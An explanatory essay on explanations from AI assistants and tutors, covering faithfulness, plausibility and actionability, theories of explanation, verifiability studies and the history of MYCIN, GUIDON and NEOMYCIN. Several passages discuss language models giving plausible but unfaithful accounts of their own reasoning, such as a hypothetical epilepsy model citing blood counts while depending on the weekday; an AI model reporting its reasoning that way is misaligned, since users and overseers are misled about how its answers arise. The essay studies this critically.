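# Explanations from AI assistants and tutors: what makes them usable, and whether they match the system's reasoning

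## What it means for a system to explain itself

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to help people understand what an artificial-intelligence system does and why. It began in the 1970s with expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to a specialist's problem. One of them, MYCIN, advised doctors on infections and could list the rules behind a diagnosis. Intelligent tutoring systems, programs that teach, developed alongside them. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the US defence research agency DARPA, treats the two as parts of one history. Today the same program often does both jobs. A language model, the kind of program behind current chatbots, may help a doctor choose a drug dose and teach a child long division.

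An assistant helps a person finish a task or make a decision, and it succeeds if the immediate result is good. A tutor helps a person learn, and it succeeds if the person can later do the thing without it. The same product can play either role. If a student asks a chatbot for an answer and copies it into her homework, the chatbot has done well as an assistant and probably failed as a tutor. What counts as a good explanation also depends on the role. Mueller and colleagues cite psychological research by Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo in which what counted as good depended on the learner's goals.

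### One sum, three texts

Suppose a price of 100 rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. The system gives 96 as the final price, but the person expected 100.

A shopkeeper who only has to check the figure needs one line: 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so 100 becomes 96. He can verify it in seconds, and a longer explanation would not improve his decision.

The same line proves to a student that 100 is wrong but doesn't show her why it looked right. She needs something like this: "The rise is 20% of 100, which is 20, and it brings the price to 120. The fall is 20% of 120, which is 24, leaving 96. You took away only 20, as though the second percentage still applied to the original price." A student who follows this can work out related cases herself. If the fall comes first, the price goes from 100 to 80 and then to 96, so the order makes no difference. A rise and fall of 10% takes the price from 100 to 99.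 In general, a rise and a fall by the same fraction r multiply the price by (1 + r)(1 − r) = 1 − r², which is always less than 1 unless r is zero.

A report of the system's own computation is a third text, and its content depends on the system. For a pocket calculator, it might be that the device multiplied 100 by 1.2 and then the result by 0.8. A language model may have done the multiplication itself, passed it to a calculator program, or reproduced the answer from its training text, where this exercise is common. The answer is 96 in every case. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses a similar example, the value of 5! (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120). An accurate report of how a model found 120 might describe memorisation, or a procedure quite unlike a human's. The paper points out that neither would help a student learn factorials.

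The three texts are about different things. The line for the shopkeeper is a subject explanation because it is about percentages, and it would be true even if computers had never existed. The sentence about taking away only 20 is about the person's error. It is also a contrastive explanation, which is one that explains why the answer is this one rather than a named alternative (why 96 and not 100). The last text is about the system's own choice.

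A tutor's choices include its hints as well as its answers. Suppose the tutor holds back the answer, 96, and asks the student, "20% of what?" She may reasonably wonder why she got that question. Perhaps her answer of 100 matched an error on the program's list, or perhaps every student gets the same hint at that point. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) (XAI is short for explainable AI) describes a study that gave nine university students a button in a tutoring program to ask about its hints, with separate options for why the system gave a hint and how it chose it. Sometimes the choice a system has to explain is a mistake. SAMI, a program at Georgia Tech that suggests contacts to students on an online degree, can misread a post by someone who works in Atlanta and was born in Seoul, and record Seoul as the current home. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026)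 reports that when a user complains, SAMI corrects the entry and explains step by step what went wrong and what it changed.

People easily mistake an explanation of the subject for a report on the system, because both can use the same words. "1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96" is true of the price however the system reached its answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Camburu's warning that a sound argument for an answer is independent of the process by which a model reached it.

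### Two meanings of "self-explanation"

Researchers use "self-explanation" for two activities that have little in common. In educational psychology, it is something students do, which Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994), in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, define as generating explanations to oneself. They had eighth-grade pupils read a passage on blood circulation and explain what they understood by each sentence after reading it. They argue that textbooks leave out so many connections that readers have to supply some of them to understand the text. In computer science, the term usually refers to explanations that a program produces. Sushri, Dass and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Cognitive and Generative AI for Self-explanation in Interactive AI Agents*, apply it to agents that can explain their own reasoning and behaviour, and Agarwal and colleagues apply it to the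 reasons that language models give for their answers.

Both senses appear in educational software, sometimes close together. Sushri and colleagues built their explaining agent into a program for learning ecology, and their introduction cites benefits of self-explanation in "multimedia learning environments" without saying who did the explaining. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) uses the older sense. Its researchers instructed a language-model tutor to evaluate the user's self-explanations and correct any misconceptions in them.

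Two longer terms keep the two meanings of "self-explanation" apart. Learner self-explanation is a student's own account, to herself or to the tutor, of why a step is right. System self-explanation is a system's account of why it produced its own answer or action. In the price example, the student self-explains when she works out that the fall applies to 120, and the system does so when it outputs "I multiplied the two factors". Students produce learner self-explanations but only read the system's, so a finding that students learn by explaining to themselves does not show that they would learn by reading what a machine reports about itself.

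### What a language model produces

A language model generates text by computing a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next, selecting one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The answer is the part of this output that responds to the user's request. Many current models first write a reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought. Asked to raise 100 by 20% and then cut the result by 20%, a model might write "20% up makes 120; 20% of 120 is 24; 120 − 24 = 96" before answering. Each later step takes the trace as input, so the trace can affect the answer, but it doesn't always, and it never shows the computation within a single step. Some products instead show a summary of the trace, written by the same model or another one, which can leave out things that mattered. A post-hoc explanation is text the model generates after the answer. If the user asks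 how the model got 96, the explanation can't have affected that number, because the model had already produced it. The explanation may still be accurate, but the model is likely to write "I multiplied 1.2 by 0.8" whether it did that calculation or recalled the answer.

*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) also uses "post-hoc" in a wider sense, for techniques that help people understand an opaque system's behaviour without revealing its algorithm. Such a technique may be part of separate software, so a post-hoc explanation does not always come from the system that gave the answer.

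### Faithful, plausible, actionable

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the system's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to keep the two apart, having found that many conflated them or did not specify which they meant. They also found many competing terms. "Fidelity" in older work often means faithfulness, but it sometimes refers more narrowly to how often a simple stand-in model, such as a decision tree, reaches the same decision as the system it is supposed to explain.

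Actionability is how far an explanation helps a person decide or act better. Mansi and colleagues define it as the ability to support practical action, and from interviews with nine doctors and five teachers they catalogued 60 actions that rest on 12 kinds of information. They count changes of belief as actions. One doctor, asked what they would do after seeing the variables behind a recommendation, could think only of trusting the application more. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), which is about research into how models work, Orgad, Barez and colleagues count only decisions that people would not otherwise have made. They add that these decisions should ideally be improvements, but neither definition requires it. The definition used here does, because an explanation can also lead a doctor to trust a mistaken recommendation.

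Any of these properties can occur without the other two, as the price example shows. A printout of every intermediate number in the model's computation would be entirely faithful, but it would persuade nobody, and neither the shopkeeper nor the student could use it. If the system instead said that a rise and a fall of the same percentage always lower a price by 4%, the explanation would be plausible, because it sounds like a rule and fits the case. But the rule is false for every percentage except 20, and a person who applies it to a 10% rise and fall will write 96 where the price is 99. If the model never used the rule, the explanation is also unfaithful. The system might also offer no reason and tell the user to enter 100 × 1.2 × 0.8 into a calculator. This reports nothing about the system and gives the user no reason to believe the answer before doing the calculation, but it lets the user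 check the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical program that highlights the words its answer supposedly depended on. In fact, it highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn, perhaps without noticing, to trust the answers with better-looking highlights, and their results would improve. The highlights would be useful to them despite giving a false account of how the model reached its answers. Better decisions by users therefore cannot establish that an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that users' opinions cannot establish this either, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

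Faithfulness is harder to assess. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect measures, each with its own assumptions. One measure is simulatability, which is how well an observer can use a system's explanation to predict its behaviour on related cases. If the explanation says that the system multiplies the two factors, an observer should expect 99 for a rise and fall of 10%, and an output of 100 would count against the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a critic who demands perfect faithfulness will always find a counter-example.

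Agarwal and colleagues argue that doctors need faithful explanations and students need plausible ones. Their medical example is a model that estimates a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation cites blood counts and hormone levels, which reassures the physician, but the estimate actually depends on the day of the week of the appointment. The physician cannot quickly check the estimate and has to rely on the stated reasons, so the patient may be harmed if they are false. This part of the argument is persuasive, though the case is hypothetical. The part about students is weaker. The "always 4%" rule is plausible, and a student who believes it is worse off than one who got no explanation. She first needs a true account of the subject, in a form she can follow. She also needs faithfulness once she asks about the tutor's own choices, e.g. why it marked her down. The shopkeeper, though he is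 using an assistant, can do without a faithful report because he can check the figure directly.

The way language models are trained gives reason to expect their explanations to be more plausible than faithful. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the models learn from human writing, so they produce human-sounding reasons by default. A later stage of training then rewards responses that human raters find coherent. As they describe it, neither stage checks whether the stated reasons match the model's computation.

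### Required for what?

Writers on the subject often call explanation a requirement, by which they mean at least three different things. One is that people will not accept a system that doesn't explain itself. Khosravi, Buckingham Shum and colleagues, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in education*, present explainable AI as a way to increase trust in educational systems. Surveys, interviews, ratings and records of use are relevant to this claim because they show what people like, ask for and open. They cannot show that the trust is deserved. For example, readers might well rate the "always 4%" rule highly.

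Another meaning is that people cannot use a system safely without explanation. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues write that understanding how to use an AI system lets people act appropriately, and they want that understanding to cover the system's vulnerabilities as well as its capabilities. The relevant evidence comes from controlled experiments in which some of the system's advice is wrong. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance. An experimenter could give shopkeepers a series of price sums, have the system wrongly answer 100 in some of them, and count how many errors the shopkeepers catch with and without an explanation. Where safety depends on spotting a bad reason, as with the epilepsy model, tests on the model itself also matter, because users can only spot reasons that appear in the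 explanation.

The remaining claim is that people cannot learn from a system without explanation. The evidence has to come from an unassisted test, which students take after the AI has been removed, because good marks earned while using the tutor may be partly the tutor's work. Researchers usually report the difference between groups in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. If scores on a test have an SD of 10 points, a gain of 0.5 SD is 5 points.

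All three claims also need a comparison with people who get only the answer. Pocket calculators give no explanations, yet people accepted them, and most use them safely enough.

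## What theories of explanation say a person needs

Most theories of explanation are about people explaining things to each other. When applied to software, they become predictions about what will help a user or student, and an experiment could prove any of these predictions wrong.

### Why this and not that

Van Fraassen (1980) held that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. "The cut applies to 120" is only a statement about a price unless it answers a question somebody has. In his account, a why-question has three parts. The topic is the fact to explain, such as that the final price is 96. The contrast class is the set of possibilities the questioner has in mind, perhaps 96 and 100. The relevance relation determines what sort of reason counts as an answer. A student who types "Why 96?" may want a reason from arithmetic, while an engineer who types the same thing may want the steps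 the program took. On this account, a subject explanation and a system self-explanation answer different questions.

Kitcher and Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen had no adequate way to restrict what counts as relevant to a question. If anything may count as relevant, a horoscope could explain a loan decision to someone who believes in astrology. A good explanation therefore has to do more than match the question.

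The contrast class is more useful in practice. *Explanation's Many Contrasts*, a chapter that adopts this part of the theory, discusses the question of why Adam ate the apple. "Because he was hungry" may explain why he ate it rather than throwing it away, but not why he chose it over the other fruits, which would have fed him just as well. Philosophers call the alternative that did not happen the foil. Miller (2017) gives a similar example in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences. If Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot, that explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, because heat is a reason to do either.

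According to Lipton, a good answer must cite a difference, namely a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. One of his examples is paresis, a late complication of syphilis. If Smith had syphilis and Jones did not, syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, even though most people with syphilis never get it. It would not explain why Smith rather than another syphilis patient has paresis. The fact and the foil can also be compatible. Someone can ask why Jane rather than Frank won a philosophy prize even if the committee sometimes awards two. Similarly, a student can ask a tutor why she got a hint when her classmate got the answer.

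A contrastive explanation can be short because it only has to cover differences. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. To explain why it chose "beetle" rather than "spider", it only needs to mention the six legs. A full explanation of "beetle" would also have to cover the eyes, the wings and the lack of a sting. The system can also use the foil, the alternative the user asks about, to identify what the user has misunderstood.

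People often ask "Why?" without stating the foil. Miller suggests that a system could ask for it, or could assume that the user is comparing the result with the normal case. Under that assumption, a program that flags a patient for glaucoma would show her how she differs from a typical patient without it. But that assumption may be wrong. In the price example, one student expects 100 because she thinks the percentages cancel, and another expects 80 because he overlooked the rise. Telling the second student why the percentages don't cancel wouldn't address his mistake.

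Not everyone agrees that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, think that curious people often ask about a plain fact and want an unbroken chain of causes. Temple (1988), in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions*, argued that the plain and contrastive readings, properly understood, are equivalent. Whichever view is right, when a person does have an alternative in mind, a software explanation that addresses it should help more than an equally true one that addresses something else. An experimenter could test this by asking people what answer they expected and then assigning them explanations at random.

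### Explanation as conversation

Miller concludes from the wider literature that people want a few selected causes rather than all of them, that they find causes more satisfying than statistics, and that explaining is a social act. For example, a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam learns little from hearing that most of the class got 50%. She would learn more from hearing why the class did badly, and even more from hearing why she got her own mark.

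For the social side, Miller relies on the psychologist Denis Hilton, who separated finding the cause of an event from presenting it to somebody. The presenter has to close a gap in the listener's knowledge. Hilton thought explainers should follow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation: say only what they have evidence for, say as much as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant, and be clear. The most certain cause is therefore not always the best explanation. Oxygen in the air certainly helped cause the space shuttle Challenger's explosion, while a faulty seal was only a likely cause. The seal is still the better explanation because everyone already knows about the oxygen.

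Experiments support parts of this account. Slugoski and colleagues gave people a report about George, whom police had charged with assault after a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to a partner. They told some people that the partner already knew about George, and others that the partner knew about the fight. People chose causes they thought the partner did not know. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from how long he studied each week, either 3 or 31 hours. Adding irrelevant facts about the student made the predictions less extreme in both cases. The effect disappeared in a later experiment, when Tetlock and colleagues told participants that the facts had been drawn at random. People had apparently assumed that nobody would mention a fact without a reason.

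For software, this suggests that padding an explanation with true but irrelevant facts will make readers give less weight to the relevant ones. The prediction is plausible but needs its own test, because Tetlock's participants were judging a student, not a machine's advice. What counts as "no longer than needed" also depends on what the reader needs. In a study that Miller describes, Kulesza and colleagues explained a song recommender's choices to its users. Users who got correct and complete explanations understood the recommender most accurately, but this took more effort, which someone who only wants a song has little reason to make.

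Readers may not notice when an explanation has failed. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write a step-by-step account of how each one works. People rated their understanding lower after trying to write the account. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it weaker for simple facts such as the capitals of countries. Their participants were rating what they already knew. If the illusion extends to explanations people have just read, users will say they understand an AI system and then fail to predict what it does next.

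Michael Scriven argued that repeating an explanation does not show that a person understands it, and that she should be able to answer new questions. Miller reports that Douglas Walton built on this by proposing that an explanatory dialogue should end with a test of the listener's understanding. A tutor can easily give such a test, but users of an assistant would soon tire of it, so for assistants the test has to take place in the laboratory.

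### What the explanation is for

Hilton's rules concern what the listener knows, while Leake (1990), in *Task-Based Criteria for Judging Explanations*, asked what a person wants to do with the explanation. A robbery victim who learns that an open window attracted the robber can prevent the next robbery. A complete account of the robber's motives would not make the victim's house safer, but a social worker who wants to rehabilitate the robber needs that account. Leake distinguished eight tasks, each with its own requirements for an explanation.

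To predict similar events, a person needs a cause that makes the outcome likely and sets the case apart from ordinary ones. They must also be able to find out about it in time. Poor concentration may explain why a team lost, and a coach might notice it in the locker room, but a gambler can't observe it before betting.

To control future events, a person needs to know a cause they can block and when to block it. Someone who has burnt a cake knows that a cooler oven would have saved it, but if they turn the oven down for everything, other dishes will be underdone. To repeat a good outcome, a person needs to know a set of causes that they can either bring about or count on.

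To repair something, a person needs to identify a fault that someone can fix and that won't recur once fixed. If a short circuit burnt out a television's transformer, a new transformer will burn out too unless the short circuit is fixed. To assign blame, a person needs to know who could have prevented the event or who willingly contributed to it. To choose a response, a person needs only enough information to decide between the options. An insurer who has to rule out suicide can stop investigating after learning that the man died in an airliner crash, but the family's lawyer also needs to know whether anyone was negligent.

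Leake treats the other three tasks briefly. A passenger can adopt a driver's unusual route once he connects it with a plan he knows, such as avoiding rush-hour traffic. An economist testing a theory will look for explanations that use its rules. The third task is to change how other people see an event. A driver who has taken a wrong turn might tell his passengers that their captivating conversation distracted him, an explanation that serves the driver himself. Miller sees the same possibility in software, since a designer who wants users to trust a system may do better with a convincing explanation than with the most likely one, even though the users would not want this.

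Leake built some of these criteria into a program called ACCEPTER and gave it two explanations for an imaginary recall of Audi cars. In one, the cause was poor quality control at a supplier. In the other, it was a flaw in the transmissions, which Audi's own quality controllers didn't check. Both could be true. For a mechanic, ACCEPTER rejected the explanation about the supplier, because he can't repair past quality control, and accepted the one about the transmission, because he can replace a part. An investigator looking for someone to blame might well prefer the explanation about the supplier. The ranking of two true explanations should therefore change with the user's task, and researchers will miss this if they ask people only how good an explanation is.

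Leake's eight tasks fit assistants better than tutors. He concentrates on people who explain a surprising event for their own benefit, and he does not include studying a subject for its own sake.

### Checking the answer

The most important task for an assistant's user is deciding whether to accept its advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with this only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. The paper's standard is complementary performance, in which the person and the system together do better than either would alone. If the system is more accurate than its user, an explanation that merely increases the user's trust will raise the user's accuracy, but the system would do just as well without the user.

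Their example of cheap checking is a maze. The system says that a route leads from the entrance to the exit, and it draws the route. Finding one may require an exhaustive search, but following a drawn line takes only as long as the line. The gain can be large enough to make a poor adviser useful. Fok and Weld imagine two people who sort images into 1,000 classes, one with 80% accuracy and the other with 50%. The system is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both people see exactly when it is right. They accept those answers and do the rest themselves. Their expected accuracy is

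0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

A system with accuracy a and a person with accuracy h have a combined accuracy of a + (1 − a)h, which is higher than either alone unless one of them is always right or always wrong. The formula assumes that the person checks without error and that the system's mistakes are not concentrated in the cases the person finds hardest, and it leaves out the time spent checking.

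Even a maze is not always easy to check. If the drawn route runs through a wall, another route may still exist. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them doesn't answer it. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest routes to all three would be enough. This is only partly true, because the user can compare the routes' lengths but can't tell whether each is the shortest way to its exit.

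When a system forecasts whether a defendant will commit another crime, the usual explanation lists the factors it weighed most heavily, such as the defendant's age. This tells the user what the forecast is based on. Even a better explanation would not tell the user whether the forecast will come true, because that also depends on circumstances that neither the user nor the system has information about.

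The usual definition of appropriate reliance also suits forecasts poorly. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records and the system gives the same advice on both, but one repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, the lender should have followed the advice in one case and ignored it in the other, although nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld would instead judge the lender's strategy, which is sound if he relies on the system whenever he can expect it to do better than he would. Their definition is fairer for forecasts, though the usual one works well enough for sums and mazes, where the user can find out the answer.

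As evidence, Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in five, and all five showed complementary performance, meaning that the person and the system together did better than either alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 did not show it. The remaining three did, but so did the same teams when people saw only the system's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves, after the results were published. A stronger test would have independent judges rate, before each experiment, how easily people can check its explanations.

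Fok and Weld also conclude that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. People often reach an answer by intuition and argue for it afterwards, and a listener can use the argument if it is sound. This is convincing for the maze, as it was for the shopkeeper's sum. But a user who can't check the answer may still be able to judge the system's reasons, if they are its real ones. Fok and Weld mention a program that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung, which should make a doctor distrust the diagnosis. Fok and Weld expect such cases to be rare, because systems often make mistakes for credible reasons and sometimes reach the right answer for bad ones.

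### Explaining so that someone learns

Verifying the 96 is enough for a shopkeeper, but a student may still get the next sum wrong. In *The ICAP Framework* (2014), Chi and Wylie classify study as interactive, constructive, active or passive, according to what the student visibly does. A student who only reads the explanation of the 20% fall is passive. If she underlines "20% of 120" or copies it out, she is active. She is constructive if she produces something that the text did not contain, such as her own reason why the order of the two changes makes no difference. Learner self-explanation belongs in this category. Interactive study is a dialogue in which both partners are constructive and respond to each other.

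Chi and Wylie predict that students learn more as their engagement moves from passive to active to constructive to interactive. If they are right, a tutor that explains well will often teach less than one that gets the student to explain, and typing messages does not by itself make a chat interactive. A student who writes "ok, next" after each message is barely doing more than reading. But the categories describe behaviour, which is only a rough guide to thought. A student may be working things out while she reads quietly, and an explanation she constructs herself may be wrong.

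The tutor must therefore choose when to tell a student something and when to withhold it, a choice that Koedinger and Aleven (2007) call the assistance dilemma in *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma in Experiments with Cognitive Tutors*. Telling her saves time and prevents errors, but she may then not think it through. Withholding it makes her do the work, and she may remember more, or she may flounder and learn nothing. Koedinger and Aleven did not offer a general rule. They wanted research to find the conditions under which each option is better.

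One such condition is what the student already knows. *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) describes how guidance that helps beginners can become useless or even harmful to more advanced students. A beginner has no method for percentages, so a full solution spares her a search that would use up her working memory. An advanced student already has a method and must spend effort reconciling it with an explanation she doesn't need. A tutor should therefore explain fully at first and less as the student improves. The testable claim is an interaction: the same explanation should raise beginners' scores on an unassisted test more than advanced students' scores, which it might even lower.

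Hilton's rules are consistent with part of this, since they also require the explainer to leave out what the listener knows. But they require the explainer to supply what the listener doesn't know, and a tutor sometimes has to let the student work that out.

### Assistant and tutor compared

Taken together, the theories suggest different explanations for the two roles.

| | Assistant | Tutor |
|---|---|---|
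| Aim | A good answer or decision now | The student's ability to do without help later |
| What to explain | Whatever lets the user check the answer or choose an action | The subject and the student's error, plus the tutor's own choices if she asks |
| Whether to withhold | Seldom, apart from what the user already knows | Often, and more as the student improves |
| Measure of success | Better decisions than the user or the system would make alone | Results on an unassisted test with new problems |
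| Where faithfulness matters | Where the user can't check the answer and has to judge the reasons | Where the tutor accounts for a mark, a hint or its view of the student |

An assistant may sometimes have reason to withhold its recommendation too. Fok and Weld discuss systems that present evidence for and against several options but recommend none, so that the user has to think. They note that this takes more time and effort, which a doctor may accept for a difficult diagnosis but a shopkeeper setting a price will not.

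### Acting on a doubtful explanation

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to the explanations that language models give of their own answers. They call these explanations highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially highly actionable. They write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", and that actionability complements faithfulness rather than replacing it. They advise people to treat the explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning.

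It is consistent to call the explanations both doubtfully faithful and potentially actionable, because "potentially" allows for a condition that many explanations fail to meet. But the claim that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation is too strong as a general rule. The shopkeeper can check "1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96" and act on it even if the model never did the multiplication. The claim also conflicts with the advice to treat explanations as arguments, which can be sound however the model reached its answer.

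The rule holds for some of the uses that Herrewijnen and colleagues propose. One is having a language model put a technical analysis of a system into plain words. Those words have to be faithful to the analysis, and the analysis to the system, or the reader will be misled about both. Another is auditing a system that makes decisions by itself, where an invented reason could hide the real fault. The rule does not hold for a third use, in which the model lists the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and the doctor decides. The evidence has to be true and relevant, but the list need not describe how the model works.

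Treating an explanation as an argument protects the doctor only if she evaluates it. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. Their article is an opinion paper and reports no experiment, but they propose comparing people's decisions with and without the explanations. They also doubt that current tests of faithfulness suit language models.

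Theory cannot establish how often people check an explanation when they could, how often a faithful explanation would expose a bad reason, or when a particular student should stop getting full solutions. Theories may also give a tutor conflicting advice about a confused student, with Hilton's rules favoring an immediate answer and the ICAP framework favoring another attempt. To find out which works better, researchers have to try both and compare how students do on a test they take without help.

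## What builders of advisers and tutors learned about explanation

Since the 1970s, researchers have studied what explanations require by building systems that give them. A working system shows that a certain kind of explanation is possible, and its failures can reveal requirements that nobody predicted. But like case reports in medicine, most accounts of these systems have no comparison group, and the builders often chose the examples and judged the answers themselves. These accounts therefore can't show how often an explanation helps people, or by how much.

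### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of if–then rules, and the program worked backwards from a goal. To choose a treatment, it had to identify which organisms might be causing the infection. It searched for rules with conclusions about organisms and tried to establish each rule's conditions, prompting the doctor for information when necessary.

Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983), in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, reproduce part of a session about a patient named Mary. MYCIN asks whether she lives in a crowded environment. The question comes from rule 533, which in shortened form reads:

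*If the patient has bacterial meningitis, a stained sample of spinal fluid shows no organisms, and the patient lives in a crowded environment, then there is weak evidence that Neisseria meningitidis is a cause.*

When MYCIN requests information, the doctor can type WHY instead of answering. MYCIN then displays the rule it is applying in English, with the conditions already established and the conclusion that would follow from a "yes". If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves one step up the chain of rules and shows that the organisms must be identified to choose a treatment. HOW moves down the chain and shows which rules MYCIN used, or could use, to reach a goal.

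These commands began as a tool for programmers. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's developers recall that Edward Shortliffe added a command called RULE to help him find errors. It displayed the current rule in Lisp code. The group then realised that an English version would partly justify each question to a doctor. Randy Davis renamed the command WHY and had the program record its chain of rules, so that users could ask WHY several times in a row. The developers expected doctors to insist on explanations, and a later survey of physicians supported that expectation.

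MYCIN's explanations were faithful because it produced them by translating the rules it was using, but they left out things that users needed. Hasling and colleagues point to the order of a rule's conditions. MYCIN establishes that the infection is meningitis before it considers whether the meningitis is bacterial. The expert who wrote the rule was following a strategy of going from the general disease to the particular one. But the strategy existed only in the order of the conditions, so MYCIN could follow it but not explain it.

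MYCIN's rules also lacked justifications. Wallis and Shortliffe (1982), in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, give the example of a user who asks whether to treat a *Pseudomonas* infection of the blood with the antibiotic carbenicillin. All of MYCIN's first choices combine carbenicillin with another antibiotic because the two drugs strengthen each other's effect, but the rule doesn't include that reason. An expert would know that reason, but a novice might wonder why one drug isn't enough.

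The developers found other faults when they examined some of MYCIN's poor answers. MYCIN handled each question separately, so users had to repeat what they had already mentioned. It also misinterpreted questions, since a simple one could mean four or five different things depending on what the user knew and what had come before. Users who wanted a summary of several rules could add a number to WHY, but Wallis and Shortliffe report that they seldom did. Examining poor answers shows that these faults existed, but not how often they led a doctor to a worse decision.

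### Teaching from the same rules

William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, used its rules and patient cases in a tutoring program called GUIDON. He added a separate set of teaching rules and a rating of the student as beginner, advanced, practitioner or expert. GUIDON also kept an overlay model, which represents a student's knowledge as a subset of the expert's.

An overlay model can record what a student hasn't learned yet, but it can't represent false beliefs. The student who takes 20% of the original price a second time is using a wrong rule, which is not in any subset of the right ones. Brown and Burton dealt with such errors in BUGGY, another program of the period, by cataloguing the mistaken procedures that students use in addition and subtraction.

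MYCIN's missing justifications did more harm in teaching than in giving advice. Its developers point out that a doctor may already know most of the rules and only need reminding, but a student doesn't already know them. A student learns from rule 533 that crowding is weak evidence for one bacterium, but not that the bacterium spreads through close contact, so she has no reason to apply the idea to a soldier who sleeps in a barracks. Wallis and Shortliffe write that Clancey's additions helped students learn efficiently from MYCIN's rules, but they give no test results.

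Clancey then developed NEOMYCIN, which represented the strategy of diagnosis explicitly. When Hasling and colleagues described it, it had 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 metarules, which are rules about what to do next. None of them referred to medicine. The medical facts were in a separate part of the program, and NEOMYCIN applied the general strategy to them as it diagnosed a patient.

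This changed the answers to WHY. When NEOMYCIN asks whether Mary has a fever, it can explain that it is trying to decide whether she has an infection, and that fever is strongly associated with infection. When it asks whether she has been in hospital recently, it explains that it is filling in her general medical history. The user can also type ABSTRACT to see the principle without the patient's details. For example, NEOMYCIN asks how severe Mary's headache is because severity is a characteristic feature of headaches. The abstract version is to ask about the characteristic features of any new finding, which a student can do with her next patient, whatever the complaint.

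To produce these answers, NEOMYCIN records which metarule started each task and which hypothesis the task was about, then inserts those details into a general sentence. This works only for decisions that the builders have written as tasks and metarules. Some decisions were hidden in ordinary program functions, and Hasling and colleagues had to rewrite two of these before NEOMYCIN could explain them properly. NEOMYCIN also states its strategy without justifying the metarules behind it, which Hasling and colleagues leave to future work.

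Their only evidence about users is a one-sentence report that, in trials, people needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate explanations of strategy. They give no figures, but the finding is plausible. If it is right, a tutor should teach what meningitis is before teaching how to search for it.

### Reasons that are missing from the code

*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) explained why such programs may fail to justify their advice. Swartout worked on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose poisonous dose is only slightly larger than its helpful one. In spring 1979 he asked medical students and fellows to run the program and ask him their questions aloud. Some asked how the program had calculated a figure, which it could explain by translating its code. Some were unsure about a term, such as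 whether "stable" kidney function could still be abnormal. Others wanted a justification, such as why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, and the program couldn't provide one.

For example, the program could report that if a patient's blood calcium was above 10, it set a reduction factor to 0.75. It did this because high calcium makes the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm that digitalis also promotes. Programmers need to know this to write the instruction, but the computer can carry it out without that knowledge. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder. Translated code also contains steps that mean little to a doctor, such as adding a condition to one of the program's internal lists.

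Programmers can instead write explanations by hand and store them in the program, which Swartout calls canned text. But they may later change the code and forget to update the text. They also have to anticipate every question.

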